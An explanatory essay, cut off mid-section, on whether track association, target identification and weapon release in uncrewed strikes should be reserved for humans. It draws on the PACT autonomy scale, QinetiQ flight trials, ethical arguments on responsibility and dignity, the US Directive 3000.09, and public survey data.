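# Which decisions in a weapons engagement should be reserved for a human: track association, target identification and weapon release

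## The decisions in an uncrewed strike and the ways a person can share them

An uncrewed combat aircraft is an armed aircraft with nobody aboard. Its operators sit on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft, and software does much of what a crew would otherwise do. Before the aircraft strikes, a person or a machine has to determine whether a sensor has detected an object, which sensor reports belong to that object, what the object is, whether the rules allow an attack on it, and when to release the weapon. Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from detecting an object to striking it and assessing the result. A more neutral term is "engagement chain".

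Machines can now take part in every step of a weapons engagement. The think tank CNAS (2021) lists functions that the US military has automated over the decades, including acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot, and steering the weapon in its last seconds. Someone therefore has to settle which decisions a person must keep. Most of the argument concerns three of them. Track association means deciding which sensor reports, or which tracks from different sensors, belong to the same object. Target identification means deciding what a tracked object is and whether it is a specific target, or a type of target, that forces may attack. Weapon release means committing a weapon to an attack by firing, dropping or launching it. Armed forces usually reserve identification and release for people and leave association to machines.

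### A launcher among lorries

Suppose one operator in the back seat of a fast jet controls four uncrewed aircraft. An enemy missile launcher built on a heavy truck is somewhere on the roads below. It can drive out of cover, fire and hide again. Civilian lorries of about the same size use the same roads. Two of the aircraft carry radar that detects moving vehicles, the third carries a daylight and thermal camera, and the fourth carries guided weapons.

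The case is invented, but a British research programme flew nearly this arrangement in 2007, with simulated weapons. Ernst and colleagues expect that planning and managing the tasks of escort drones will become a main function of future fighter pilots, and that flying itself will matter less.

Air forces usually describe the chain in six verbs: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the first four to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted that forces would be able to find and target "anything that moves". "Engage" and "assess" were added later. Eight steps are better for dividing work between people and machines, because none of the six verbs names track association and identification falls under more than one of them.

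The first decision is detection. The system takes in raw signals, in this example radar echoes and heat, and reports that something was at a certain place at a certain time. The radar tells vehicles from the ground by their difference in speed, so it may raise a false alarm over a large fan turning on a roof, and it may stop detecting a launcher that parks.

Software then combines successive reports into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and heading, each with a margin of error. The track can end when the truck goes under trees, or continue along the main road after the truck has turned off.

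Track association determines which track each new report belongs to and whether tracks from the two radars follow the same vehicle. It does this by statistical matching, which runs continuously alongside the tracking and combines reports and tracks from all the aircraft into a single list of objects, each with its own history. The main danger is a swap. For example, the launcher and a lorry may reach a junction together, slow down, and leave by different roads, and the software may join the launcher's history to the lorry. Any identification of the launcher made before the junction is then attached to the lorry, and the operator's screen may show nothing unusual.

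Target identification is the judgment that, for example, a tracked truck is a missile launcher and belongs to the enemy. It draws on the track and any other relevant evidence, such as camera images or intelligence about where launchers are hidden. An error either sends a weapon at a civilian truck driver or leaves a launcher free to fire.

Armed forces differ on when identification happens. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), puts positive identification in the "fix" step when a target turns up during a mission. Positive identification is the standard of certainty about a target's identity that orders require before an attack. In the U.S. Air Force's *Targeting*, confirmation that the target is hostile belongs to the "engage" step, together with the order to attack. Under *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for targeting by combined services, identification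 begins before the engagement and continues throughout it, in case something on the ground changes the decision. An order that "a person identifies the target" could therefore mean that the person does it once, ten minutes before the strike, or keeps doing it until impact. If the two trucks meet at the junction after a single identification, the strike kills the lorry driver, whereas an operator who is still identifying the target has a chance to notice.

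The next decision is whether to attack. It starts with an identified and located target and the restrictions that apply to it. For the Joint Chiefs of Staff, these include the law of war, rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when, against what and on whose authority force may be used), a list of places that nobody may strike, and guidance on harm to bystanders. The decision produces an approved target, a chosen means of attack and an estimate of the damage around the target. It can be wrong even when the identification is right. For example, the truck is the launcher, but it has stopped at a fuel station with a queue of families, and whoever approves the attack relies on an estimate made before the queue formed. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements, and recommends working on them in parallel with the earlier steps.

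The person who approves an attack is often not the person who fires. If a target was not in the orders before take-off, the operator may need a controller elsewhere to declare the aircraft "cleared to target". This is one reason to separate the decision to attack from weapon release. Release requires the approval, an aim point and a working weapon. It can go wrong even if every earlier step was correct, because the coordinates are two minutes old, a friendly aircraft is passing underneath, or an electrical fault fires the weapon without a command.

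After release, guidance steers the weapon towards its aim point, or towards the object its seeker has locked onto, until impact. The seeker's lock may shift from the launcher to the lorry in front of it. Some weapons accept a late command to turn away onto empty ground, but others cannot be diverted once released.

Assessment uses images taken after the strike to judge what the weapon hit and whether the target still works. Smoke can hide an undamaged launcher. A burning lorry can be mistaken for a destroyed launcher, and then the search ends while the real one drives off. According to the Joint Chiefs, staffs generally do not recommend another attack based on the first assessment, though a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss.

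### In, on and out of the loop

A person's share in these decisions is commonly described in terms of "the loop". With a human in the loop, the chain stops at a decision until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine goes ahead and nobody can step in, because there is no radio link, no time, or nobody watching.

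People tend to apply these phrases to whole weapons, which causes confusion. In the hunt for the launcher, the same operator can be in the loop for release, on the loop for identification and out of the loop for association within the same minute. The two standard categories of weapon are similarly limited because they depend only on target selection. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is supposed to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Neither category specifies who joined the radar reports together or who judged that the truck was a launcher.

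### Six levels for each decision

The Cognitive Cockpit project, funded by the British Ministry of Defence, developed a finer scale called PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks). The project built a software assistant for overloaded fast-jet pilots, and PACT divides tasks between the pilot and the assistant. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) describes PACT's six levels. The middle four are named after the British Army's terms for kinds of support.

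| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Everything | His or her own performance |
| 1 | At Call | Advises, only on request | Keeps full authority | Advice, on request |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises | Accepts the advice or not | Advice beforehand |
| 3 | In Support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Accepts the advice and authorises the action | Advice beforehand, results afterwards, alerts on failure |
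| 4 | Direct Support | Acts as advised unless the pilot revokes | Can revoke the action | Results, alerts on failure |
| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt | Failure warnings; performance only if required |

The largest change on this scale is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 an action waits until the pilot authorises it, but at level 4 it goes ahead unless the pilot revokes it, even if the pilot is busy, distracted or undecided. Levels 0 to 3 put a person in the loop, and level 4 puts a person on the loop. Level 5 also counts as on the loop if the pilot is watching, since the pilot can still interrupt. PACT is a scheme for a pilot inside the aircraft, so it understandably has no level for a machine that nobody can reach, such as an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its radio link.

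Taylor and colleagues call the arrangement "contractual autonomy". The pilot makes a contract with the automation for each task, usually before the flight. The contract sets the task's normal level, and it can also list other levels the task may move to and the conditions for moving. The pilot can also change a level by hand in flight. In one of their examples, the release of chaff (reflective strips that an aircraft throws out to confuse radar) is normally at level 5. If less than 30 per cent of the chaff remains, the contract allows a drop to level 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1.

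The same method can be applied to each decision in the launcher strike. Detection, tracking and association would probably run at level 5, since two radars produce more reports than one person could sort by hand. Identification might be at level 3. The software would propose a truck as a launcher and show its images, but the label would take effect only if the operator accepted it. The operator might want level 2 for the decision to attack, with the software estimating the blast area and the operator weighing it against the people nearby. Release could again be at level 3, with the operator authorising the shot and the aircraft timing it for when speed and angle are right. Guidance would be at level 4 if the weapon accepts a command to turn away, and at level 5 if it does not. Assessment might return to level 2.

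A commander might choose other settings, such as identification at level 4 in empty desert with no lorries nearby. But one setting can depend on another. An operator who accepts the identification of a truck at level 3 relies on association, at level 5, to keep the label on that truck.

### QinetiQ's trials

QinetiQ, a company that Britain formed out of its defence research agency, applied the idea of variable levels to strike missions, in work that the ministry began funding in 1998. When White (2001) wrote *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, much research on uncrewed combat air vehicles (UCAVs) aimed for as much autonomy as possible. White argued that people would ultimately keep some degree of control. White also argued that political constraints, as well as the machine's intelligence, determine how the operator and aircraft share decisions, and that this sharing determines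 what information they must exchange and in what form. If White is right, making the machine more intelligent does not by itself take a decision away from a person, and choosing a level for a task also means designing a display for it. White wanted the operator to work in concert with the system instead of merely issuing commands and receiving data, and considered this partnership particularly important for authorising weapon release. White cites an early paper on PACT.

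Flight trials came five years later. QinetiQ had converted a BAC 1-11, a small twin-engined airliner, into a stand-in for a UCAV (FlightGlobal, 2006). It flew from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire from January 2006, at first only to test automatic flight management. Pilots handled take-off and landing and acted as safety monitors for the rest of the flight. In October it flew autonomously, with the operator's control station in the rear cabin. A simulator connected to the same station added up to three more aircraft. In the first flight demonstration, the operator directed the group at a strategic level, while software agents, programs that reason about their tasks, organised the aircraft tactically and ran the sensors, communications and weapons (The Engineer, *Autonomy at Qinetiq*). The demonstration included a simulated ground attack on a moving target.

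The control station had what Jon Platts, who led QinetiQ's research on autonomous systems, called a "variable autonomy interface". At one extreme, each aircraft sought approval for every action it took. At the other, an aircraft chose its own target and worked out how to attack it, and the operator had only final authority over weapon release. In that second setting, the operator has no part in identifying the truck and has to judge the machine's choice from whatever information it passes along, though this would still count as having a human in the loop.

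If one operator controls four aircraft and each sends its own approval requests, the operator has more requests to answer and the radio link carries more traffic than with a single drone. QinetiQ therefore placed software agents between the operator and the group, so that one human decision had the same meaning for every aircraft.

In 2007 the operator moved into a fast jet. *QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV autonomy* (2007) describes flights in which a Royal Air Force test pilot flew a Tornado while commanding the BAC 1-11 and three simulated aircraft. The five aircraft carried out a simulated attack on a moving ground target. The drones organised themselves, sensed possible enemies and aimed their weapons, while the Tornado pilot kept the final decision to fire. With no real weapons and only one real drone, the flights mainly tested whether one busy pilot could run such a group, and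 tested the pilot's judgment of targets much less. Tony Wall, who ran QinetiQ's air division, said that much work remained before anyone could consider such a system for operations.

QinetiQ also put people through missions in a detailed simulation. Operators felt pressed to answer requests for approval, and they rejected proposals when they were unsure. They needed to see the images behind a proposal to judge it.

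Rejecting when unsure is a sound habit when an error could harm a lorry driver, and it suits level 3, where the attack stops if the operator refuses or doesn't answer. But if the system sends poor evidence, operators will often refuse and launchers will escape. At level 4, the habit protects no one unless the operator acts on the doubt in time. The pressure to answer is more troubling, because a person who hurries may approve a strike as well as refuse one.

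QinetiQ developed the operator's interface through simulation during the project, and the station that flew in 2006 let the operator see the evidence. One of its four screens showed images from the aircraft's sensors. The others showed the wider situation, the panel for commanding the group and setting its autonomy, and each aircraft's position and health. The equipment on trial also included a laser that lit up the target for a last identification before an attack, and software to help recognise it. The designers simplified the displays in the ground version to avoid overloading the operator with information. These changes deal with the missing images but do less about the feeling of being hurried, which depends on how many requests arrive and how long each can wait.

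QinetiQ has since demonstrated the handover of an uncrewed aircraft in flight between operators in two separate crewed aircraft. This adds the question of whose approval counts at a given moment. T3E reports that in another QinetiQ project, the software between the aircrew and a swarm of small drones includes authorisation in its name, "Collaborative Airborne Planning Task Evaluation & Authorisation Manager".

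### Mandatory human decisions

A human decision is mandatory if the system is built never to make that decision without a person, or if its users are ordered never to let it do so. A level that the operator can raise or lower at will is only a preference. In PACT terms, the contract for a task with a mandatory human decision rules out levels 4 and 5 under all conditions, much as the chaff contract ruled out levels 3 and 1.

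Platts described QinetiQ's approach to such decisions at a conference in London in November 2006. FlightGlobal reported that human authority would concentrate on interpreting rules of engagement, selecting targets and releasing weapons, a list that did not include track association. Platts said that "some of these decisions have to be made by the human being", and that the mandate would probably change with the mission and the campaign, and "possibly on a day to day basis". The software allowed for this by tagging each decision with the conditions under which the system could make it.

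A list of decisions reserved for a human is binding while it stands, but its protection depends on whoever can edit it. A commander who can remove target identification from the list can withdraw that protection overnight. Some designers put the limits in a separate part of the software. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes a layer of fixed logic, separate from the mission-planning software, that checks every proposed action against rules of engagement, human authorisation and safety policies. Such a layer makes the limits harder to bypass by accident, though people still write them.

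*Automating the Right Stuff* quotes the rule that people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. The law can require a human decision when it imposes a duty that the machine in use cannot meet, such as target verification, which means doing everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful. Sari (2026) argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object selected for engagement. Rules of engagement can require a human decision when a commander forbids any release without the approval of a particular person or rank. Safety clearance, the formal finding that a weapon and its carrier are safe enough to use within stated limits, can do so if the limits include keeping the weapon locked until a person consents.

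## The case for a person identifying every target and releasing every weapon

A commander can reserve a decision for people in one mission and hand it to software in the next. The strict view removes that choice for two decisions by requiring a person to identify each target and a person to release each weapon in every mission, however good the machines become.

### Who holds the strict view

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, comes closest to this position. He argues that the law of war already implicitly requires human judgment in each decision to use lethal force. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), Asaro considers such a decision legitimate only if a trained, well-informed person answers for it and has enough time to deliberate.

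Asaro's committee published three minimum standards in 2014, which Horowitz and Scharre (2015) quote in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. First, the weapon's commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and be able to react to any changes since the attack was planned. Second, that person must take an active mental part in the attack, with time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary, and what else the attack might harm. Third, there must be a quick way to stop the attack.

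Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group says this control requires a positive human action to start the attack, people who are accountable for the result, and adequate information, including the reason for proposing each object as a target. It wants this control over each individual attack, but one attack may include several objects, so a single approval could cover three launchers parked together.

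Larger organisations use the same phrase more loosely. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate other autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that attacks only radar stations could remain legal under such a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded in 2012, calls for new law to ensure human control over the use of force.

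The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can sound stricter. Kathleen Lawand, then head of its arms unit, said in 2018 that "decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans". But a working paper by the ICRC (2026) proposes elements of a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons, and its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that leaves the amount of control open. In 2017 the organisation said that control involves predictable weapons, supervision with the ability to intervene, informed operators, and limits on tasks, targets, place and time. A weapon that picks its own target could meet all of these conditions.

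### Why the two decisions go together

Someone who releases a weapon without identifying the target approves an attack on something they have not seen. Asaro and Article 36 both use the example of a person who must press a button whenever a light comes on. The person fires a weapon with each press but knows nothing about who or what it will hit. QinetiQ's setting in which the operator only gave final approval for release would come close to this if the operator had no images to judge.

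Requiring a person to identify the target but not to release the weapon has a different weakness, because the situation can change between the two steps. After the operator has correctly identified the launcher, the software may swap its track with a lorry's, or the launcher may stop beside a queue of families. If the machine then decides when to fire, nobody looks again before the weapon leaves the aircraft. Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge of the Royal Air Force, quoted by DiNapoli, makes a similar point. He argues that, under the law of armed conflict, the last assessment should fall to "the human at the end of the delivery chain".

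The person who identifies the target need not be the one who releases the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre point out that in a strike planned in advance, lawyers, staff and commanders may choose the target while the pilot only delivers the weapon, and each is responsible for their own part. But the pilot still needs some way to tell that the target in the sights is the one the others approved.

### The argument from responsibility

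Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an armed aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom a court should try, and the answer leads to this argument:

1. A war is just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
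2. If a weapon truly makes its own decisions, nobody can. Its designers and commander did not control what it decided, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
3. Using such weapons in war is therefore wrong.

Sparrow bases the first premise mainly on respect. He argues that killing enemies when nobody answers for their deaths treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also gives a practical reason, which is that prosecuting war crimes requires someone to prosecute. On this account, a weapon is unacceptable when its nature typically leaves nobody to blame, not merely when it causes accidents. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, treats Sparrow's paper as the classic statement of the responsibility gap.

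*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) attacks the second premise by arguing that Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them is incoherent. On this view, the machine is responsible if it really decides, and otherwise responsibility stays with the people who built it and sent it out. The Uehiro Centre's post *what the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), drawn from the paper, concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us".

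Sparrow's paper contains the start of a reply. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to fall in a grey area between devices whose behaviour others determine and full moral agents. A machine that learns from experience would soon become somewhat unpredictable, which makes blame hard to place whatever one calls its choices. This reply is stronger for software that keeps learning in the field than for a fixed program that engineers have tested thoroughly. One could also answer that a commander who sends out a weapon known to be unpredictable is to blame for sending it.

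Sparrow accepts that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the gap for a while, but expects the military pressures that produce autonomous weapons to remove the approval as well. The person who gives the approval may also take the blame without having had control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely, yet nobody who developed it has faced any known consequences. An operator who approves a strike on a mislabelled lorry could end up in the captain's position. Holding the operator responsible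 for the strike is fair only if the operator had the means to discover the mistake.

### The argument from dignity

Asaro and Christof Heyns, who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, would object even to a machine that never broke the law. Horowitz and Scharre report that Asaro derives the need for human control from rights to dignity in the Geneva Conventions and other documents. They cite Heyns for the view that weighing civilian deaths against military gain is a moral judgment, which people should make even if machines could do it lawfully. The argument can be put this way:

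1. People whom an attack may kill have a right to a decision by a human being, who understands what taking a life means.
2. A machine sorts data and has no such understanding.
3. A person must therefore make the decision, even if a machine would make it as accurately.

The main objection is that much of ordinary war would fail this test. A gunner shelling a map square sees none of the people there. Troops entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant, and a pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. If these attacks are acceptable, dignity cannot require much thought about each victim. The objection is harder to answer if a machine would mistake fewer lorries for launchers than people do, because insisting on a human decision would then get some drivers killed.

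A defender can reply that the gunner's commander at least chose to attack that place at that time. Anti-personnel mines, by contrast, leave it to chance who dies, and Sparrow accepts that they are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for that. But this reply lowers the standard from identifying each target to choosing a place and a time, which a commander also does when sending an autonomous weapon to one stretch of road for one hour.

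The harder objection is that a machine may be more accurate than a person. To answer it, a defender of human control must either deny that the machine is more accurate or accept some extra deaths to keep the decision human. The dignity argument is most persuasive when a machine selects people as targets, a use Human Rights Watch wants banned outright. It is less clear when the target is a missile launcher, although a launcher has a crew who could be killed.

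### The argument from moral agency

Another argument starts from the person who decides, instead of the victim:

1. Only someone who can act for moral reasons, and can therefore refuse, may decide to kill.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, and no set of programmed rules can capture moral reasoning in full.
3. A machine therefore may not decide to kill.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* attributes both claims in the second premise to the philosopher Duncan Purves and colleagues. It again objects that the machine decides nothing. The commander who launches the weapon has reasons, good or bad, and could have refused to launch it. One can also question the first premise, since an attack on a lawful target may be lawful even if the soldier shoots for a bad reason, such as hatred.

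The best reply is that people refuse to launch and refuse to fire at different times and with different information. A commander can refuse to launch only because of what he or she foresees, while the person at release can refuse to fire because the launcher's crew has just climbed out with their hands up. Engineers can program a weapon to hold fire in such cases, but only in those they thought of and its sensors can recognise.

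This is a good reason to want a person at release, but its strength depends partly on how often people notice what the machine misses and whether they act on their doubts. In simulation, QinetiQ's operators rejected proposals when they were unsure.

### Horowitz and Scharre's three components

Horowitz and Scharre approach the question from existing practice. They consider the robot arms control committee's standards unrealistic, because commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. After comparing how people control weapons on land, at sea and in the air, they propose three components of meaningful human control:

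1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

To meet the first condition in the hunt for the launcher, the operator must look at the image of the truck and decide, rather than press "approve" because three more requests are waiting.

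The second condition requires the operator to know much more than the image shows, including how old the identification is, whether the truck has just passed a junction beside a similar lorry, how far the blast will reach and who is nearby. Someone else may supply part of this, such as the damage estimate. Horowitz and Scharre do not expect every person in the chain to have all this information, but they rule out blind trust.

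The third condition requires engineers to have tested the tracking software on similar trucks that meet and separate, and the operator to know how often the software swaps their tracks. The weapon does not have to accept a command to turn away after release, as long as the operator knows beforehand that it won't.

Suppose instead that a commander sends an armed aircraft over empty desert for an hour to attack any vehicle that matches a launcher's target profile, the description of a category of target that a machine compares with its sensor reports. The strict view forbids this mission because nobody identifies the individual vehicle, but the three components might allow it. Horowitz and Scharre consider human control to be present in the defensive systems that at least 30 countries use to shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. People set the rules for these systems, switch them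 on and supervise them, but need not approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether human control must extend to every individual attack.

### The dispute over US policy

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch criticises the directive for leaving unclear what level is appropriate and who decides. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and fielding, but the department can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review. The directive covers only the Department of Defense, so it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

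The directive's 2023 revision removed several references to "control". An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the physical act as well as the mental one. The group welcomes a new requirement that designs keep engagements within an intended geographic area. Its main complaint is that the directive bans no autonomous weapon outright, whereas the strict view demands a person behind each attack.

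DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, also wants the department to adopt meaningful human control and to stop talking about humans in or on the loop. People can draw the loop's boundaries differently, and a person can be "in" it without understanding anything. The phrase also draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system. DiNapoli considers control generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it by designing, testing, operating or supervising the system, and less control at one stage requires more at another.

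This standard would apply to target identification even when the software is not part of a weapon. In a 2020 exercise, the US Army tested the programs Prometheus, which recognised threats and generated their coordinates, and FIRESTORM, which matched targets with weapons. The directive covers neither program because neither is a weapon system. If a rule reserved only weapon release for a human, such software could do most of the identifying before an operator saw anything.

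However, DiNapoli does not require a person behind each strike. He compares supervising a swarm of drones to making popcorn in a microwave, where a person cannot control each kernel but can stop the machine if the popcorn starts to burn. A swarm's supervisor may learn of an error only after a weapon has hit the first lorry. The supervisor then controls the system in DiNapoli's sense, but no human judgment protected the lorry's driver. DiNapoli regards the standard's flexibility as a strength, comparing it to the "reasonable person" test in negligence law, while holders of the strict view object to that flexibility.

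### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adult internet users in early 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each group ranged from decision support to full autonomy. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives average answers from four of the countries.

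| Use or statement | UK | Germany | US | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
| AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |
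| Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.71 |

In all nine countries, respondents rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and gave the lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention. Support fell as automation increased, and removing the human reduced it more when the use was lethal. Even so, the average rating for the autonomous lethal system was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom.

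People therefore agree strongly with the principle behind the strict view but apply it much less strictly to a particular weapon. The question's wording may explain part of this, since it describes a defensive system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield and doesn't mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect moral opposition to matter more for an offensive weapon. For the defensive system, respondents' belief in AI's general benefits predicted their ratings about four times as strongly as principled opposition to lethal autonomy did.

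These results suggest that a government would meet more unease over removing people from lethal decisions than over most other military uses of AI, but they cannot show that the strict view is morally right. The survey also did not test that view directly, because no question separated identification from release or covered whether a person should approve each attack. The ratings for AI that identifies possible air-strike targets suggest that many people might accept machine help with identification, but the question did not specify whether a person then confirms the target. No question gave error rates, so the survey does not show how many respondents would give up human control for a machine that killed fewer civilians. It also did not include Ukraine, where people live with these weapons.

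## The case for letting the weapon and the setting decide where human judgment goes

Horowitz and Scharre left open whether a person has to control each individual attack. The American and British governments hold that this depends on the weapon and the setting. They agree with the strict view that people must exercise judgment over the use of force, but they allow that judgment to come at different points for a missile aimed at a bridge, a gun that protects a ship and a drone that hunts launchers. In some cases a person picks the target and fires, while in others the person's last act is to choose the area and switch the weapon on.

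The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes close British equivalents of the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight". In its broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, the ministry promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has adopted Article 36's phrase but lets the context determine how much human involvement it requires. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases mentions target identification or weapon release.

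The American rules are the easiest to examine, because Directive 3000.09 defines kinds of weapon and attaches different requirements to each.

### Three kinds of weapon

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* sorts weapons by whether a human or the machine selects the target. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select and engage targets themselves but allow an operator to step in.

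| Category | What the operator does | What the machine may do | In the hunt for the launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific target group | Find, track and identify candidates, rank selected targets, time the shot, home in | The operator picks a truck; the aircraft chooses when to fire |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon and can stop an engagement | Select and engage | The aircraft picks a truck and attacks unless the operator stops it |
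| Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon within set limits | Select and engage | The aircraft searches a road for an hour and attacks any truck that matches |

The semi-autonomous category comes closest to the strict view, but it requires less of the operator. Software may already have labelled the truck a launcher, and selecting it may only mean accepting that label. The directive requires displays to be understandable and show the system's status, so that operators can make informed decisions, but it does not require that the operator see an image of the target. Software may also time the shot, so a person need not trigger the release.

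The category also includes "fire and forget" weapons that lock on only after launch. The operator relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If a lorry is driving beside the targeted launcher at that moment, the seeker may lock onto the lorry instead, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An operator who selects three launchers parked at a depot and sends an aircraft to attack them is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. The same aircraft is an autonomous weapon if the operator sends it to attack any launcher of that model.

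The directive doesn't mention track association separately. It lists tracking only among the functions that a machine may perform in a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator selects a launcher as the target, and the software then swaps two tracks so that the missile hits a lorry, the directive calls this an unintended engagement. Designers and testers have to make such engagements rare, but nobody has to approve the track association.

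### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

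At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intends. They also check that the design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they need trained operators, a completed legal review, evidence from realistic tests and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

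Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review, though not from ordinary testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming.

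The last three exemptions cover only weapons used against objects, so a supervised weapon that selects people as targets needs senior review even if it defends a base. The rules apply the context view by exempting a ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision but requiring review for a drone that chooses trucks on a public road. The three officials may still approve the drone, or the deputy secretary may waive the review.

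### When communications fail

The directive covers a lost radio link only through its general rules. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of "failure", and designers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. They must bring unintended engagements down to an acceptable level, though not necessarily the lowest possible, while the weapon still does its job. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must break off or get further input from the operator. Without a link it cannot get that input, so it must break off.

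A lost link does not always stop an attack, though. If the operator selected the truck before the jamming began, the aircraft may continue the attack as long as it stays within those limits. A semi-autonomous aircraft may not attack anything if the operator had not selected a target. Designers could add a mode for jammed areas in which the aircraft picks its own target, but the aircraft would then need senior approval because it would have an autonomous mode.

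The directive therefore doesn't reserve any particular decision for a human in every case, and it sets out how officials can approve a weapon that selects its own targets. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe American practice, but the directive doesn't require it. Commanders can add requirements of their own, such as positive identification by a person, through rules of engagement.

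### Control through the targeting cycle

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that critics who doubt this is human control look only at the weapon and overlook the people who plan its use. Merel Ekelhof, another targeting scholar, who commented on Roorda's chapter, also looks for human control in the whole targeting process rather than in its last step.

Take a bridge that carries enemy supplies. Before the formal cycle begins, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, sets the campaign's goals and approves broad sets of targets, such as transport links. The commander of the joint force turns these into goals for the operation. Roorda then describes six phases, based on NATO's 2008 doctrine:

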